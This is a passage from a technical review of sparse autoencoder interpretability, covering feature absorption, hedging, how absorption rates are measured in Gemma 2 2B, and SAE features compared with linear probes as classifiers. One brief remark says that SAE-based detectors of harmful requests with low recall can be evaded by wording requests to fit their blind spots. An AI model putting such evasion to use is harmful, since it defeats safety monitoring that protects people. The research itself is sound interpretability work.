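$$\text{separate features: } 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

$$\text{absorption: } 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

The parent feature now fires on 20 of every 25 cases, so its recall is 0.8. Its precision is still 1, because it never fires without the parent concept. The penalty falls even more in SAEs that penalise the number of active features, since the average number active falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

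A parent usually has more than one child. If each child occurs in 5% of inputs and no two occur together, the same calculation gives:

| Children with their own feature | Average penalty without absorption | Average penalty with absorption | Parent feature's precision | Parent feature's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.4 |
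| 4 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.2 |

With four child features, the "parent" feature fires only on the cases that none of them covers. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the parts is "none of the other specific categories". The table also suggests why wider SAEs absorb more. They have room for more child features, and each one can take cases away from the parent.

### How the feature stays silent

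A "starts with S" feature can fail to fire on "short" even though the "starts with S" direction is present in the activation vector for that word. This is possible because training can change the feature's encoder weights, which determine when it fires, without changing its decoder direction.

In the example above, the parent feature's encoder can use the weights $a - b$. On an ordinary S word this gives an activation of 1, and on "short" the two parts cancel:

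$$(a - b) \cdot a = 1 \qquad\qquad (a - b) \cdot (a + b) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The decoder direction is still $a$, so a researcher who compared it with a probe for "starts with S" would find a perfect match and no sign of the exception. Because the encoder and decoder differ in this way, one proposed remedy forces them to share their weights.

### The toy model and the proof

In the first version of their 2024 paper, Chanin and colleagues wrote only that absorption was "likely a logical consequence" of the sparsity penalty. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 adds an experiment and a proof.

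The experiment used four concepts with perpendicular directions in a space of 50 dimensions. The first occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with exactly four features on 100 million inputs. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they made the second concept occur only when the first did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The feature for the first concept kept the correct direction but stopped firing whenever the second was present. The feature for the second concept pointed along the sum of both directions. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected.

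Only the hierarchy changed between the two runs, so it must have caused the absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that absorption doesn't require superposition, because the directions don't overlap. Absorption is therefore not evidence that the language model stores "starts with S" badly, since the SAE can produce the gap even when the model represents the feature clearly.

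The proof covers every degree of absorption between none and full. A number $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. The parent feature fires at $1 - \delta$ on child inputs, and the child feature's direction becomes $b + \delta a$ to make up the difference. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout. With the rates from the toy model, the average penalty is

$$0.20 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta)$$

It falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25. The final value is lower than the 0.27 calculated above because, in the proof, the child feature's direction can grow longer than 1, so the feature doesn't have to fire more strongly.

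*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the proof considers only this one family of weights, without biases and with directions of any length. It shows that absorption beats keeping the features separate, but not that the best possible SAE would absorb. The freedom in length turns out not to matter for the comparison. If all directions must have length 1, the penalty on a child input is

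$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This also falls all the way, from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 with full absorption.

Dorrell's result from the section on splitting is more general, since it shows that no optimal dictionary contains a child feature that fires only when its parent does. Dorrell also tested this on an SAE for GPT-2 small. The 3,700 features that fired often enough to check form about 14 million pairs, and none of these pairs broke the rule on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words rarely fires on English text, but on French Wikipedia it fired every time a certain grammatical feature did.

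One would expect this if training removes nested pairs, but it doesn't show how much absorption there is. A pair can pass the test if the narrower feature occasionally fires without the broader one. The SAE may also have split some general concepts completely, leaving no parent feature.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption differently. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error, and the SAE's activation function keeps the features sparse. They prove that when concepts form a hierarchy, training can settle on an absorbing solution because changing only the encoder or only the decoder would not improve it. A better solution may exist, but reaching it would require changing both together. Their analysis uses an approximation for very rare concepts, so it may not apply to a concept as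 common as a first letter.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy SAE that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no sparsity penalty. They used 12 concepts and allowed two active features per input on average. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten concepts in 15%.

These numbers leave too few active features for the concepts present. An input contains 2.14 concepts on average, more than the two features allowed:

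$$10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$$

If the parent feature doesn't activate whenever the child is present, the SAE needs only 1.9 features on average, which fits the allowance. Absorption therefore lowers the reconstruction error in this design by freeing a place for another feature. The experiment doesn't show whether the SAE would still absorb if it had room for more features. A larger allowance might make a difference, as with the splits that Peng and colleagues studied in embedding models.

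### Why the examples give no hint

The top examples of feature 6510 are words that start with S. "Short" isn't among them, but neither are most other S words, so its absence doesn't stand out. Suppose "short" made up 1% of all S tokens. Even if a feature fired on every S token, 20 randomly chosen examples would leave out "short" 82% of the time, and 100 examples would 37% of the time.

The examples for feature 1085 look just as consistent. They all contain the word "short", so a reader has an obvious label and no reason to think about spelling. Both features would probably do well in an intruder test. But switching off feature 1085 to remove the idea of shortness would also remove the information that the word starts with S.

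Chanin and colleagues could find the gap because they knew the first letter of every token. They could list the words starting with S on which feature 6510 did not fire and see which features fired instead. Nobody has a complete list of cases for concepts such as bias or deception, and the researchers are especially worried about features meant to detect these.

Gaps like this may also affect attempts to change a model's behaviour. The researchers tried to make Gemma 2 2B give the wrong first letter for a word by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and raising the feature for another letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit often worked, but the results varied widely between words. On some words the model switched completely to the new letter, and on others nothing changed. Absorption would explain the failures, because zeroing feature 6510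 has no effect on a word where it is already inactive, but the researchers didn't check whether this was the reason.

### Partial absorption

In the main toy model, every concept that is present has a strength of exactly 1. A real model probably represents a concept more strongly in some contexts than in others. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent feature often fired weakly instead of falling silent. They call this partial absorption. These are some of their inputs, with the resulting activations:

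| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent feature's activation | Child feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child feature's direction contains a fixed mixture of parent and child, so it can't adjust one without the other. The numbers fit a child feature that always supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction. The parent feature adds the missing 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1, and 0.12 when it is 0.9. At 0.75 nothing is missing, so the parent feature doesn't fire. Even with this correction, the activations in the second row add up to only 1.49, compared with 2 for separate features.

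Whether partial absorption lowers recall depends on what counts as firing. If any activation above zero counts, the second and third rows are hits and only the last is a miss. With a cutoff at 60% of the maximum, like the one in the Boltz-1 study, the feature would miss all three inputs that contain the child. In an intruder test, the weak firings would fall into the lowest deciles, so someone who looked only at the strongest examples wouldn't see them.

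Partial absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. In another version of the toy model, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1. A person reading the examples might conclude that the parent concept was only weakly present in those inputs, although it was there at full strength.

### Precision and recall across 26 letters

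The "short" case comes from one SAE, but the same study compared first-letter features across the Gemma Scope SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. As the first section described, these features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

Absorption may explain the low recall. Training a very sparse SAE strongly favors having few active features. A feature such as "starts with S" applies to a large share of all tokens, so leaving it off wherever a more specific feature can represent the same information avoids many firings. In a less sparse SAE, this pressure is weaker and recall is higher.

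Absorption doesn't explain the low precision at a high L0, because it never makes a feature fire in the wrong place in these examples. The features may instead become mixtures of several concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes later experiments in which features did this when L0 was too high, and merged concepts that tend to occur together when L0 was too low.

On average, the F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. But rare letters such as Z scored best at the lowest L0, while others did so at around 30 to 50. A researcher who chose the best L0 for one letter would therefore get worse features for another.

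Absorption has many chances to occur in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which produced the same trade-off, because about two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies. But the data also contain correlated concepts and overlapping directions, and the averages don't show how many of the missed cases are due to absorption, correlation or overlap.

### Measuring the absorption rate

A feature can miss cases for reasons other than absorption, so a low recall doesn't reveal how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues developed a measure that counts only the misses for which they could identify a responsible feature. For each letter:

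1. They find the main feature for the letter. If it has split, for example into uppercase and lowercase, they include all the parts, using the F1 rule from the section on splitting.
2. They collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires. If there are more than 200, they draw a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, they estimate how much the model's score for the correct letter would fall if they removed each active feature.
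4. They count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other feature.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens starting with S, the main features don't activate on 200 of them, and 60 of those 200 meet the conditions in step 4. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the main features miss 20% of the tokens.

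The absorption rate rose with width and was higher in sparser SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 35%, which varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs, including some that keep a fixed number of features active, on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, hundreds in all.

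The researchers think the true rate is higher than their measure shows. If two features jointly represent the first letter, neither may stand out enough to count. The measure also misses partial absorption, because it requires the main features to be completely inactive. It can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because around layer 18 the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will write the answer. After that, removing a feature from the word has little effect, whether or not the feature absorbed anything.

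But the measure could also count some misses that aren't absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has reported how often this happens. The cosine threshold is a weak filter because two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space have a cosine similarity above 0.025 about 11% of the time. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold mainly to avoid running slow ablations on obviously irrelevant features, and say that most absorbing features have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15.

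The ablation in step 3 is much stronger evidence, but removing a feature for a word might stop the model from recognising the word. The model would then get the first letter wrong even if the feature contained nothing about spelling. The second experiment on "short" was designed to address this problem, but the absorption rate doesn't include that check. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases and report that other values would work about as well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3 for the required lead in the ablation effect. The exact cutoffs are therefore less of a concern, but a failure to recognise the word could still be counted as absorption.

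The appendix of the paper suggests a version that doesn't need ablation. It measures how much of the "starts with S" direction in the activation vector comes from each feature:

$$\text{share from feature } i = \frac{f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot s}{x \cdot s}$$

Here $s$ is the direction of the probe, $x$ is the activation vector, and $f_i(x)$ and $d_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$. If the main feature is inactive and another feature supplies a large enough share, the token counts as absorbed. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* explains that SAEBench uses a measure of this kind, which works more consistently across layers. However, the measure shows only where the information is, not whether the model uses it.

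This version can also add up the shares of several absorbing features and include cases where the main feature still fires weakly, so it can detect partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest using it to estimate how much absorption an SAE contains. To measure how well a feature works as a classifier, they prefer to count only the cases where the feature does not fire at all.

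## When a feature misses a case, is the feature, the model or the label at fault?

In the standard account of absorption, the feature is at fault. Gemma 2 2B represents "starts with S" on the word "short", but the SAE's main S feature doesn't activate there. A miss can also happen because the model barely represents the concept in that case, which leaves the SAE little to detect. Or the label may be wrong, because whoever read the feature's examples named a concept that the feature doesn't quite match.

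Most of the evidence for telling these causes apart comes from Zhang and colleagues, who returned to first letters.

### Concepts and features as sets of tokens

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and a feature as the set of tokens on which it fires. The concept "starts with S", for instance, is the set of all tokens that start with S. This is close to class nominalism, the philosophical view that identifies a concept with the things it applies to, as opposed to the Platonic view that a concept exists independently of them. Treating both as sets is practical because every mismatch between a feature and a concept can be measured by counting tokens.

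The study used 36 SAEs from SAEBench, all for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Half are ReLU SAEs, which use a threshold of zero, and half are Top-K SAEs, which also limit firing to the $K$ largest activations. Their L0 ranges from 18 to 694.

The inputs were the 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token counted once, so a miss on an obscure word fragment weighed as much as a miss on "short". A linear probe correctly identified the first letter of 95.8% of the held-out tokens.

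For each letter, the researchers picked one or more parent features, starting with the one whose encoder weights line up best with the probe. They counted absorbed tokens with a measure like SAEBench's, which requires another feature to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. The widest Top-K SAEs absorbed 22% to 32% of a letter's tokens at an L0 of 20 to 40. Top-K SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more absorbed at most 2.4%, and ReLU SAEs at most 7.8%.

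### The feature that takes over "stasis"

Zhang and colleagues tested the usual assumption that an absorbing feature stands for a child concept, like "short", whose cases all belong to the parent. They counted a feature as lying inside its parent if the parent fired on at least 70% of the same tokens, and none of the 7,067 features that had absorbed at least three test tokens met that threshold.

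This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a parent feature doesn't fire where absorption happens and so rarely fires together with the feature that replaced it. The "short" feature would probably fail the same test, even though every "short" starts with S. In the six Top-K SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which an absorbing feature fires don't start with the letter, which is harder to reconcile with the usual account of absorption.

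In a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features and an L0 of 40, the parent feature for S is number 3477, which has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It misses 682 of the test tokens that start with S, and 486 of these count as absorbed. Feature 2108 alone absorbs 306 of those, including "stasis", "stal" and "STOR".

Feature 2108 seems to detect "st" anywhere in a token. It fires on 4,379 tokens, and only 56% of them start with S. The others have the two letters further in, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". Someone who saw only tokens that start with "st" might label the feature "starts with st". Many tokens fit both this concept and "starts with S", but each concept also covers tokens that the other doesn't. On tokens that fit both, the "st" feature fires instead of the S feature.

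Feature 2108 can also supply too much of the "starts with S" direction. On "stasis", it supplies 1.15 times as much as the activation vector contains, and on "stal", about twice as much. The excess remains as an error unless the rest of the reconstruction cancels it.

Most absorbing features are much narrower than this one. They tend to stand for a word or a stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem", or "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". Two words in the second group start with L and two with A, which shows how half of a feature's tokens can fall outside the letter. Each of these features typically accounts for only about 1% of the parent's misses. In the widest Top-K SAE at an L0 of 40, a letter has about 79 absorbing features, and it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

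How often a parent goes silent depends heavily on the SAE's sparsity. These are averages over the letters for the widest Top-K SAEs, where a "specific feature" is any other feature with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

| L0 | Share of the letter's tokens on which only a specific feature fires | How often the parent fires when a specific feature does | Parent's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
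| 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.80 |
| 160 | 4% | 91% | 0.42 |
| 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 |

At an L0 of 640, the gaps disappear, but the parent feature fires on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is one stage of a single relation between general and specific features, and that anyone who describes an SAE's structure should state its sparsity.

### Features that respond but lose their place

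A Top-K feature doesn't fire if the number its encoder computes is zero or negative, or if that number is positive but not among the $K$ largest. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a specific feature fired and the parent didn't. With $K$ at 20, the parent's number was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. So the parent usually did respond to the letter, but other features had larger numbers.

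In the toy model of absorption, the encoder's weights cancel and the parent's number drops to zero. In these SAEs it usually stays positive but is far too small. For $K$ of 80 or more, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so raising $K$ on a trained SAE would activate hundreds of other features before the parent. In ReLU SAEs, an inactive parent has a number of zero or less by definition, but it still ranked in the top 0.3% to 3% of features.

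Other features narrowly miss the top $k$. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, who tested whether features still fire after a text is paraphrased, measured the gap between the last feature to make the top $k$ and the first to miss it. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the share of texts with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. These near ties help explain why paraphrasing removed so many borderline firings.

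One of their examples is the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language". One feature ranked 128th on this sentence, the lowest rank that counted. In a paraphrase about a musical group that surpasses language barriers, the same feature ranked 155th. Some features in these examples had values of zero or less on the original sentence, so they hadn't really fired there either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues therefore use the examples to illustrate the mechanism and don't calculate a failure rate from them.

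Narrowing the label would be a poor response to a miss like this. No concept seems to apply to only one of the two sentences, and the result depends on which other features happened to be active.

### How many misses does absorption explain?

Zhang and colleagues report two results that seem to conflict. In Top-K SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 of 80 or less, absorbing features account for 50% to 71% of the parent feature's misses. Overall, however, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's "node" misses count as absorbed.

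The node is instead the feature that fires on the fewest tokens in total, among those that fire on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens. A parent feature that has lost a large part of its letter to absorption can't qualify, because its recall is too low.

Both answers can be right about the same letter. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with it. The parent feature misses 400 of them, and 240 of those misses (60%) count as absorbed. The parent's recall is also 60%, which is too low for it to be the node. A broader feature is the node instead, and it misses only 30 tokens, of which 6 (20%) count as absorbed. The two published figures also cover different sets of SAEs, since the first excludes ReLU SAEs and the denser Top-K ones, where absorption is rare.

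The likely cause of a miss depends on how the researcher found the feature. Absorption probably causes most of the misses when the researcher uses a probe to pick the best-aligned feature in a sparse Top-K SAE, but fewer than half when the researcher picks a feature because it already fires on nearly all of the concept.

The miss rate alone is a poor predictor of absorption. Across the SAEs, its correlation with the absorption rate was 0.15. When the researchers counted only misses where another feature strongly associated with the letter fired, the correlation rose to 0.95. The difference comes from the sparsest ReLU SAEs, those with an L0 below about 50. Their parent features fire on 9% to 70% of the letter's cases, and usually no other feature for the letter fires on the rest. These SAEs don't really have a feature for the letter, so there is nothing for another feature to absorb.

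### Features that mix two concepts

An SAE may also be too small to give each concept its own feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report that when two concepts are correlated and only one has a feature, the SAE mixes part of the other concept's direction into that feature. They call this hedging. It comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

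The effect appears in an SAE with a single feature. Take the parent and child directions $a$ and $b$ from the toy model of absorption, with the parent alone in 20% of inputs and together with the child in 5%. If the feature's direction turns from $a$ towards $b$ by an angle $\theta$, its average squared error is

$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A feature that points exactly along $a$ has an error of 0.05, because it never reconstructs the child. The error is smallest, at about 0.038, when the feature turns 13 degrees toward the child, so that its direction contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The SAE the researchers trained on such data learned a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this mixing, because the mixture doesn't make the feature fire more often.

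When the two concepts are a parent and its child, hedging doesn't lower recall, because the feature still fires wherever the parent occurs. If the second concept can occur without the first, the feature may fire on it by mistake, which lowers precision. If the two concepts occur together less often than chance, the SAE mixes a negative amount of the second into the feature. The feature then responds less when both are present, and it could miss cases where the first concept is already weak.

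The researchers looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing the training, and measuring how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions. In one SAE, they added a single feature, which came to represent the loading of style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of this direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. Every SAE they tested, from 128 to 65,536 features wide, showed some hedging. It was much worse at 4,096 features and below, so some of the letter features in Zhang and colleagues' smallest SAEs may be mixtures of this kind.

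*Feature Hedging* therefore presents the two problems as opposites: a researcher who shrinks the dictionary to avoid absorption will get more hedging instead.

### Letters that the model barely represents

Some misses begin in the language model. The node for B misses Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", and the node for M misses those with the prefix "meN-", where N stands for a nasal sound that varies by verb. If absorption were responsible, another feature would supply the letter's direction on these verbs. Among the verbs that the probe classified correctly but the parent feature missed, Zhang and colleagues found that only 1 of 84 "ber-" verbs and 6 of 243 "meN-" verbs counted as absorbed.

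They conclude that Gemma encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly. The probe's accuracy supports this. The most common kind of node fires on nearly all of its letter's tokens and on many other tokens. For these nodes, the probe was right on 97% of the letter's tokens that the node fired on and 36% of those it missed. These figures are medians over many SAEs and letters. The missed tokens were mostly non-English words.

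The evidence isn't conclusive. The absorption criterion requires a single feature to supply 40% of the letter's direction, so it would miss a letter split among several features that each supply less. A probe can also fail on a group of words because the model stores their spelling along a different direction. One simple check would be to ask Gemma for the first letter of each verb. If it usually answered correctly, it would have to store the information somewhere that both the SAE and the probe missed.

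If Gemma represents the first letter only weakly, a better SAE could do little about it. The feature's recall for "starts with M" is still below 100%, which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect all words starting with M. But the low recall then reflects Gemma as much as the SAE.

### "Starts with B" or "B near the start"?

Zhang and colleagues found that a letter's node rarely matches the letter, even though first letters seem an unlikely place to find a wrong label. They compared the two in 936 cases, one for each letter in each SAE. They counted a match when the node fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and at least 70% of its firings were on the letter. Only 5% of cases matched. In the most common outcome, which made up 55% of cases, the node fired on almost all of the letter's tokens, with a median recall of 97%, but was 2.7 times as large as the letter.

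The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start. Depending on the letter and the SAE, a node fires on 25% to 90% of the tokens that have the letter in second place but not in first, and on only 3% to 27% of the tokens that have it in neither place. So "B near the start" is a better label than "starts with B", though still a rough one. The node for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", where the B comes later but begins a new word. The researchers decided to count second-place letters after they had seen their first results, so this reading needs a fresh test. When they used the feature with the best F1 score for each letter instead of the node, again only 5% matched.

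They then asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to describe the nodes. For each node, it saw 30 tokens from inside and 30 from outside, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. The rule for B had an F1 score of 0.93 on a held-out sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Even simple descriptions such as "contains the letter" typically scored only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

The held-out sample hid the problem because it contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, like the samples in detection tests. Suppose a feature fires on 500 of 10,000 tokens, and a description fits all 500 of them and 950 others. These are the scores on a balanced sample and on all the tokens:

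| | Fits the description, feature fires | Fits the description, feature silent | Feature's recall for the description | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firing and 100 silent tokens | 100 | 10 | 91% | 0.95 |
| All 10,000 tokens | 500 | 950 | 34% | 0.51 |

If we take the description as the feature's label, the feature misses the 950 tokens. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring descriptions on the whole vocabulary, which is easy for tokens but much harder for passages of text.

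A more accurate label doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses. "B near the start" accounts for many of the tokens that looked like false alarms under "starts with B". But the feature fires on only some of the tokens whose second letter is B, so its recall is lower for the broader label than for "starts with B". Similarly, "S near the start" doesn't explain the miss on "stasis", which fits both that label and "starts with S".

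### Can a narrower label remove the misses?

Every feature has perfect recall for the set of tokens on which it fires, and in Zhang and colleagues' framework that set is a concept like any other. If a label may be any set of tokens, a narrower label can always exclude the missed cases, so nobody ever needs to report low recall. Low recall is meaningful only when the concept is defined independently of the feature's own firings.

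A reader of Chanin and colleagues' forum post summarising their work on absorption suggested that a feature labelled "starts with E" may really mean "starts with E and not elephant", so the automatic description is to blame. This objection has some merit. The feature that seemed to detect HTML tags badly turned out to detect superscript tags well, and the apparent typo detector in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to errors in code more generally. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar argument that a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars may detect a shape they share, for which people have no word.

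The new labels for the two SAE features are short, and we can use them to predict cases that nobody used when writing them. From "superscript tags", we can predict what the feature will do on the next superscript tag. With a label like "starts with E and not elephant", we can predict what the feature will do on "eagle" only if we assume that the list of exceptions is complete. In the widest Top-K SAE, a complete label for a typical letter would need exceptions for the cases taken by about 79 other features, and those exceptions would probably change if someone retrained the SAE at a different width. Chanin and colleagues call such features "gerrymandered", after voting districts with oddly drawn borders.

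Simplicity doesn't settle every case, though. The exception for feature 3477 is easy to state, since "near the start, but usually not before a T" would cover nearly half of its misses. Deciding whether such a boundary exists in the model or only in the SAE requires evidence that doesn't depend on the SAE's features.

A probe provides some evidence that the feature is at fault. On "short", a probe for "starts with S" gives the right answer although the feature doesn't activate. This alone isn't enough, because a probe trained for "starts with S except short" would probably work too. "Short" is easy to distinguish from other words in the model's activations. The result is stronger because Chanin and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, evaluated their probes only on tokens held out of training. The probe learned "starts with S" from other words, and the same direction then worked on the words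 that the feature missed. If Gemma treated those words as exceptions, the probe should have failed on them.

Ablation adds evidence about what the model uses. Chanin and colleagues' experiments suggest that Gemma uses the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other S words. The missed case is therefore a fault in the SAE, and narrowing the label to exclude "short" would hide that fault. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers said the work was about "measurement error in the SAE method", not about how the model spells.

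The same tests support the narrow label "starts with M, except in many Indonesian verbs", even though it sounds as contrived as "starts with S except short". The probe often fails on the words that the node misses, and other features rarely supply the missing letter. If Gemma does encode the first letter of these words weakly, the exception is a fact about the model and belongs in the description.

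For most concepts, nobody can run these tests so cleanly. The evidence may not show, for example, whether the brain sciences feature is incomplete or its label is too broad. We then have to define the concept by what the feature is for. If a company wants to detect harmful requests, any harmful request that its feature doesn't respond to counts as a miss, even if a narrower label could neatly exclude it.

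### When two measures of absorption disagree

Probes and ablation sometimes give different results for absorption. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, 2026) compared the two standard measures on whether a word is capitalised. The SAEBench measure flagged 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The older, ablation-based measure flagged none of 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

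The larger model did the task with 91% accuracy, and the ablation measure did find absorption for spelling at the same layer. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several features, as in hedging, so one of them can look dominant even though the model doesn't depend on it. The effect is small, and capitalisation was the only property of this kind with enough tokens to test properly.

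The disagreement also matters for the first-letter figures, because Zhang and colleagues' criterion resembles the SAEBench measure and involves no ablation. Their count of 306 tokens shows that feature 2108 carries the "starts with S" direction on words like "stasis", but not whether Gemma needs the feature to spell them. Ablating the feature, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", could test that.

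## Can the missed cases be recovered by combining features or changing the training?

Missed cases matter most when someone uses a feature as a detector. A company that flags harmful requests using a feature with 38% recall lets 62 of every 100 through. If the misses follow a pattern, anyone who discovers it can word all their requests to match it and avoid being flagged.

Several features together can reach much higher recall than any one of them. But finding the right features requires labelled cases, which can also be used to train an ordinary linear probe that usually detects the concept at least as well. New ways of training SAEs have reduced absorption, in one comparison by more than half, but there is much less evidence about how they affect recall.

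### SAE features against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE features as detectors on 113 datasets. Each dataset pairs each text with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text.

For each dataset, the researchers ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activation differed between the "yes" and "no" training texts. They trained a classifier on only the top 16 or 128 features and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activation vector, including a linear probe.

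They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" text gets a higher score than a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5. To see whether SAEs add anything to existing methods, they compared a toolkit of ordinary classifiers with one that also included the SAE probes. From each toolkit, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and scored it on new texts.

With plenty of training data, the larger toolkit picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and scored slightly lower on average than the toolkit without SAEs. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not improve the average score in any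 of these conditions.

Reading only the last token may disadvantage features, since one that fires on "volcano" may be inactive by the end of the text. When the researchers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. An Anthropic team had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, but on one dataset and against a weaker way of pooling the raw activations.

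Single features also fall short of a probe in a physics model. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicts the error in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passes the validation tests for that task. The probe has the advantage of using labels and all 256 numbers in the activation vector. The SAE was still useful for separating two kinds of detector activity that a standard unsupervised method merged into one direction.

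### A living-room feature that works in English

One of the 113 tasks is to detect the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" that did this almost perfectly on English texts, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUC was 0.64.

These scores give a rough idea of recall. A feature that never fires by mistake ranks every case it catches above the "no" texts and ties with them on every case it misses, so

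$$\text{AUC} = \text{recall} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{recall}) = \frac{1 + \text{recall}}{2}$$

If the living-room feature had no false alarms, its recall would be 98% in English and 28% in French. The researchers also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

Reading only English examples would not reveal this, and neither would measuring recall only on English text. The problem affected whole probes too. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes trained on the same texts.

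### Missed tokens and missed texts

A detector for whole texts doesn't need to fire on every relevant token. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied directions for labelled concepts in image and text models. They counted a concept as present if the direction's activation passed a threshold anywhere in the input. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold.

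So a feature's recall can be very low for tokens and high for texts. Suppose a feature fires on a random 10% of the tokens about volcanoes. In a text with 20 such tokens, the probability that it fires at least once is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The living-room feature's misses aren't random, so using longer texts doesn't help with them. A longer French text would contain more tokens of the kind the feature misses.

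Goldberg and colleagues trained directions on labels in a Llama 3.2 model and reached an average F1 score of 0.83 for everyday objects in photographs. Averaging activations over all tokens gave 0.67. For emotions in Reddit comments, the corresponding scores were only 0.45 and 0.28. SAE features were competitive with the other kinds of direction, and the exact threshold mattered less for them. Even directions trained with labels detect some concepts badly, so the SAE may not be to blame for every miss.

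### Adding up three features

If several features each cover part of a concept, a detector can count the concept as present whenever any of them fires. Here are three invented features for a concept that appears in 100 of 10,000 texts. They catch separate cases, and their false alarms are also on separate texts:

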